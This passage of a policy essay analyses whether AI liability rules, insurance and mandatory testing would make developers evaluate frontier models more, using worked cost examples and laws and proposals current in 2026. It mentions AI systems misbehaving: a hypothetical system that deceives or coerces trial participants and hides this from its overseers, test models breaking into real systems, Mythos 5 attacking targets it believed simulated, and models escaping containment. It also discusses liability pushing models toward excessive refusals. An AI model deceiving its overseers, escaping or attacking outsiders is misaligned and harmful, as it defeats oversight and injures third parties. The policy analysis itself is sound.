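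Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants to give safety work time to keep up without a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape the rules in their own favour.

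Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The instruments by type

The table groups the laws and proposals by their main approach. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a separate category because they require plans and disclosure but leave most testing decisions to developers.

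| Main approach | Law or proposal | How testing affects the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays victims afterwards | EU Product Liability Directive | Helps avoid defects, but care is no defence | Applies to products released after December 9, 2026 |
| | EU AI Liability Directive | Skipping required tests could count as fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| | US state tort law | Evidence of reasonable care in negligence cases | In force |
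| | AI LEAD Act | Helps against negligence claims, but does not excuse a defect | Introduced |
| | AI Agent Accountability Act | Evidence of reasonable precautions | Introduced |
| | CLAIM Act | Depends on the final text | Draft |
| Requires testing directly | California SB 1047 | Mandatory, with penalties and possible damages | Vetoed in 2024 |
| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government runs a testing programme | Not passed |
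| | Great American AI Act | Audits twice a year | Draft |
| | Senate duty-of-care plan | Government can demand proof of reasonable steps | Under discussion in September |
| | Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation | Under revision in October |
| | Amodei's plan | Mandatory assessments and outside tests | Proposal |
| Requires plans and disclosure | California SB 53 | Developer must follow its own published plan | In force |
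| | New York RAISE Act | Developer must follow its own published plan | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Rewards testing with protection | RISE Act | Protection depends on publishing evaluation methods, not on passing tests | Introduced |

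## Whether AI liability would lead to more model evaluation

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has advocated AI liability for several years, argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that developers would do more testing and red-teaming before deployment, among other things, if they had to pay for harm. In October 2026, the Trump administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause disputes over who pays.

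Liability would probably lead large developers to evaluate their models more for everyday harms, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot. It would do much less to prevent a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the developer's assets. Nobody seems to have measured either effect or surveyed developers about how liability changes their evaluations, so both predictions are based on theory and on evidence from other industries.

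The table applies the five conditions from the earlier discussion of theory. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published.

| Condition | Everyday harm, hosted model | Everyday harm, open-weight model | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can pay | Usually | Depends on the developer | Often not |
| Victims can trace the harm | Often, through stored records | Rarely | Uncertain |
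| Repair is expensive or too late | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations find the defect | If someone has thought of the right test | Less often, because users can alter the model | Uncertain |
| Results do not add to liability | Good results help in court, bad ones hurt | The same | The same, but a bankrupt developer has no more to lose |

### Whether the developer can pay

Suppose an evaluation costs $20m and lowers the yearly chance of a $10bn harm from 1% to 0.5%. A strictly liable developer that can pay the full $10bn cuts its expected damages by $50m, so it runs the evaluation. A developer that can pay only $1bn cuts them by $5m, so it skips the evaluation. Developers have a financial reason to run it only if they can pay at least $4bn.

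The largest developers can probably pay that much. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. However, a catastrophe would reduce that value just when the company needed money. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5bn copyright settlement. In the filing, Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic incident could cost more than insurers can cover.

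Liability gives even a very rich developer too little incentive to evaluate its models if the harm could exceed what it can pay. An evaluation that lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm from 0.01% to 0.005% is worth $50m a year to society, but only $5m a year to a developer that can pay at most $100bn.

This is a problem for proposals that focus on catastrophes. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1bn of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says the bill would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That is plausible for a large developer and a $5bn harm, but the incentive weakens as the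 harm grows. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

### Whether victims can trace the harm

A developer can keep records of how people use a model it hosts, but not of how they use copies they run themselves. Yale law professor Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that victims of a cyberattack would often struggle to show that the attacker had used a particular open-weight model. A developer can therefore reduce its liability by releasing a dangerous model's weights, even though this is riskier than hosting the model. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable, for five years after a model's release, for foreseeable catastrophes involving copies or adapted versions of it, but victims would still have to show which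 model was responsible.

Records do not settle every dispute about hosted models either. In the suit over the 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI alleges that he had a pre-existing mental illness.

Victims who sue for negligence must also show that better testing would have prevented their injury. Weil argues that this may be difficult because nobody can follow how a model's internal workings led to a harmful answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

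Sharing liability between companies can weaken a developer's incentive to evaluate its model as much as a lack of money does. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a new Colorado law that, in certain discrimination cases, divides fault between an AI system's developer and the company using it. If the developer in the example had to pay for only 40% of the harm, the evaluation would save it $20m, only as much as the evaluation cost. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this by exempting companies that use a frontier model and placing all the liability on developers.

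### Repairs and the limits of evaluation

Evaluation before release is less valuable when a developer can replace a hosted model within a day. Suppose a fault does $2m of harm a day, and the developer takes three days to notice it and one to replace the model, so the total harm is $8m. An evaluation that cuts the chance of the fault from 20% to 5% then saves the developer $1.2m on average, if it is liable for all the harm. If the developer has instead published the weights and people use faulty copies for a year, the harm is $730m and the same evaluation is worth about $110m to society. But if victims can trace only 1% of that harm to the model, the evaluation saves the developer about $1.1m. The developer then has slightly less reason to evaluate the published model than the hosted one, even though it cannot repair the published copies.

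Replacing a model may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. For example, withdrawing it does not undo the help it has already given someone to build a biological weapon.

In the $10bn example, an evaluation must also remove at least a fifth of the risk to be worth $20m to a developer that can pay damages in full. This may be realistic for dangers that developers already know how to test for, but less so for failures like the 2026 break-ins, which nobody had thought to test for. An evaluation also won't prevent harm if the developer releases the model regardless of the result.

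### Evaluation results as evidence

Lawyers already use evaluations as evidence. The parents' complaint in the suicide case, as Ramakrishnan describes it, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before a Google model, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

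A developer that expects good results therefore has a legal reason to test, but one that expects bad results may prefer not to, because the results can be used to prove that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead a jury to award punitive damages. In the $10bn example, a developer that skips the evaluation expects to pay $100m a year in damages, while one that runs it expects to pay $50m in damages plus $20m for the evaluation. If the results would lead a jury to increase the $50m by more than 60%, to over $80m, the developer would save money by skipping the evaluation.

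Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover what frontier models can do. Strict liability would help only partly. Victims could win without proving carelessness, but they could still use evidence of it to seek punitive damages.

One solution is to penalise ignorance as well. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that harm someone after failing to hire competent independent evaluators, or failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. If skipping the evaluation also raised the damages by 60%, running it would leave the developer in the example $60m a year better off. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose thorough documentation of safety work, because outsiders currently struggle to verify developers' claims or establish liability. Making such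 records compulsory would stop developers from protecting themselves by keeping none.

### Strict liability, negligence and safe harbours

Ramakrishnan says negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law. He also wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, to help developers and policymakers understand this exposure and how to reduce it. The choice of liability rule affects which evaluations are worth running. The table's last column shows how much a developer must be able to pay before the $20m evaluation is worthwhile.

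| Rule | Evaluations rewarded | Ability to pay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Any that find enough defects to cover their cost | $4bn |
| Negligence | Those a court would expect, often the industry's custom | $2bn if a court would expect this one; otherwise no amount is enough |
| Safe harbour | Those on the checklist | $2bn if this one is on it; otherwise no amount is enough |

The threshold is lower under negligence because a developer that does what the court expects pays nothing, even if a catastrophe still happens. The evaluation therefore removes the whole 1% risk of having to pay, not just half. This assumes that courts make no mistakes and do not require proof that the evaluation would have prevented the harm. If they required it, a careless developer would pay for only half of all catastrophes, and the threshold would return to $4bn. The safe harbour figure assumes that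 developers outside it are strictly liable.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. His example is a developer with $5bn of assets that could cause $200bn of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes:

- a basic one costing $10m, which reduces the risk from 2% to 1%;
- an advanced one costing $50m, which reduces it to 0.5%;
- a comprehensive one costing $200m, which reduces it to 0.1%.

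Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, because the advanced one costs $40m more and saves it only $25m. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive programme, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If a court required the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer would still choose the basic one. It would not spend $200m to escape liability when its expected loss, even with no safety programme, is only $100m (2% of $5bn).

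A negligence rule may also make it easier for a company's lawyers to argue for evaluations. They can tell managers that matching or exceeding the industry's best practice will help the company in court. Under strict liability, they can only say that an evaluation may prevent harm.

Negligence liability gives developers little reason to invent tests that nobody else runs. Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer followed well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. He compares this with a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious known risk can be negligent. This answers the objection about reckless releases, but a court would still find it hard to fault a developer for missing a test that no one had devised.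 Strict liability has a clear advantage in such cases because it doesn't require a court to find fault.

Strict liability could discourage some safety measures, though. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, considers a filter designed to block harmful content. If any harmful content gets through, the filter has not worked as the developer intended, so the failure could count as a malfunction however carefully the developer designed the filter. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". This liability could also make developers reluctant to set the precise safety goals that evaluators need to judge a model.

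A safe harbour works well if its checklist is good. If a $1m evaluation that finds nothing gives the same protection as the $20m one, developers will choose the cheaper one. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that submit to private governance from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Developers would still be liable for harm from their own use, such as harm caused by a model that escapes from their computers. The private bodies' rules would then largely determine how much developers test for misuse, while liability would encourage them to test for escape.

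### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to pay for. He accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter these harms, so he proposes strict liability combined with punitive damages for near misses, in which a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

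In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2bn. That $2bn is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives another $20m.

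A developer facing a $2bn award would have a strong reason to test for deception before release. But if one in ten such deployments led to a near miss, the expected award would be only $200m, a tenth of the $2bn risk. Raising the expected award to match the risk would require an award of $20bn, which brings back the problem of developers that cannot pay.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts usually award them only for malice or recklessness, and are wary of awards that greatly exceed the compensation. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

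Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates and have to make them earlier, with less information. That is fair, but regulators can be less precise. A regulator can require a $20m evaluation once it is confident that the risk justifies the expense, whereas a jury that overestimates the risk tenfold makes the award ten times too large.

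The proposal depends on smaller incidents happening before catastrophes, as the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges. Developers might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, for instance by evaluating models only for the failures that would lead to a lawsuit. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would set the damages according to how closely the small harm is linked to the large risk, which is sensible but requires another difficult estimate from the jury.

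### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants the law to require liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough to insure, or persuade investors to provide enough capital to cover the risk.

Insurance could restore the incentive to evaluate for the developer that can pay only $1bn. If the law required $10bn of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $100m a year without the $20m evaluation and $50m with it. If premiums reflected that difference, running the evaluation would save the developer $50m in premiums. But if the insurer charged every developer the same, the evaluation wouldn't lower the developer's premium. Flat premiums weakened product liability in the same way in the 1970s.

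Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers reduce harm overall. Insurance makes a company less careful because the insurer pays for the damage, so it helps only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. Some insurers audit their customers, fund safety research or refuse to cover careless companies. Others charge too little in order to win business, or encourage customers to hide information and follow safety rules only as a formality.

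Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a stake in the subject, but he recommends compulsory insurance only for catastrophes caused by a few major developers. He expects insurers to add less where the harm is small or falls on customers, because market pressure already helps there. He would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. His ideal insurer would be a mutual, which its policyholders own.

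*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) argues that a mutual funded by AI developers would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research because the developers' own money would be at stake. If five developers each contributed $2bn, the mutual could pay for a $10bn catastrophe. Each member could then lose $2bn because of a rival's careless release, so each would have good reason to demand thorough evaluations from the others. But the members might also agree on standards that suit them all and are too low.

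Most insurers are moving away from covering AI. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes government measures to build an AI insurance market. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask for evaluations, and compulsory insurance would require a market that barely exists.

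### Slower releases and mandatory testing

A developer can respond to liability by restricting its model instead of testing it. Making the model refuse questions may be cheaper than finding out which answers are dangerous. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, it might make the model refuse far more often than is good for users.

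Weil replies that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, and that the government can subsidise AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular question. This seems right, because the developer would still save money by making the model refuse to answer.

Slower releases can also reduce spending on safety. Galasso and Luo describe a model by Dawid and Muehlheusser in which stringent product liability delays a product's launch. Sales fall, so the firm has less reason to invest in safety, which is the reverse of the output effect.

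Because of these problems, some writers prefer mandatory testing, at least for the largest risks. In an economic model by Chen et al., making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can benefit society, even if it reduces research. For research aimed at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the ideal result, and regulation can do better.

Mandatory testing applies to developers regardless of how much they could pay in damages. Weil objects that regulators must first agree on which risks matter, while liability works even when experts disagree. He adds that companies have little reason to do more than the rules require. These objections are a good argument for keeping liability alongside required tests, but they don't solve the problem of a developer that could never pay for the harm.

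Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that independent experts or officials needed the power to check how developers investigate risks. Anthropic also wants mandatory checks and has delayed training its next model, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*

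### Harm done during testing

Evaluations can cause harm, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability generally does not cover a model that the developer has not sold or distributed, but negligence does. Negligence liability encourages developers to contain their models but also makes evaluations more expensive.

Suppose the $20m evaluation has a 1% chance of letting the model escape and do $500m of harm to outsiders. Spending $2m on containment cuts the chance to 0.1%, which reduces the expected harm from $5m to $500,000. A developer that does not have to pay outsiders has no financial reason to spend the $2m, while a strictly liable one reduces its expected liability by $4.5m. With containment and the remaining risk included, the evaluation costs the liable developer $22.5m, so it is worthwhile only for a developer that can pay at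 least $4.5bn, compared with $4bn before. Better containment seems worth that small increase in the threshold.

If developers pay for harm during tests but not for harm after release, the evaluation costs them $22.5m and saves them nothing, so they would save money by releasing the model untested. This could happen with an open-weight model, because investigators could trace a break-in during a test to the developer more easily than an attack by someone using a copy of the model.

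A negligence rule for testing reduces this bias slightly. A developer that contains its model properly would not pay for an escape that happened anyway, so its evaluation would cost $22m. The rule would make a larger difference for a dangerous evaluation that even good containment could not make completely safe.

Liability could also discourage developers from using outside evaluators. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a dangerous model to a trusted tester without vetting the tester properly, and an insider then steals the model and uses it to do harm. The developer could be liable for negligence. It could avoid that risk by keeping all testing in-house, but the public would then have to take its word for the results. Independent evaluators already need developers' permission to test models.

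Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from attacking real companies, but it may also make the results less useful because the test is less like ordinary use. Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems partly because it believed it was in a simulation, so a developer that relies on more artificial tests may learn less about how a model behaves when it identifies its targets as real.
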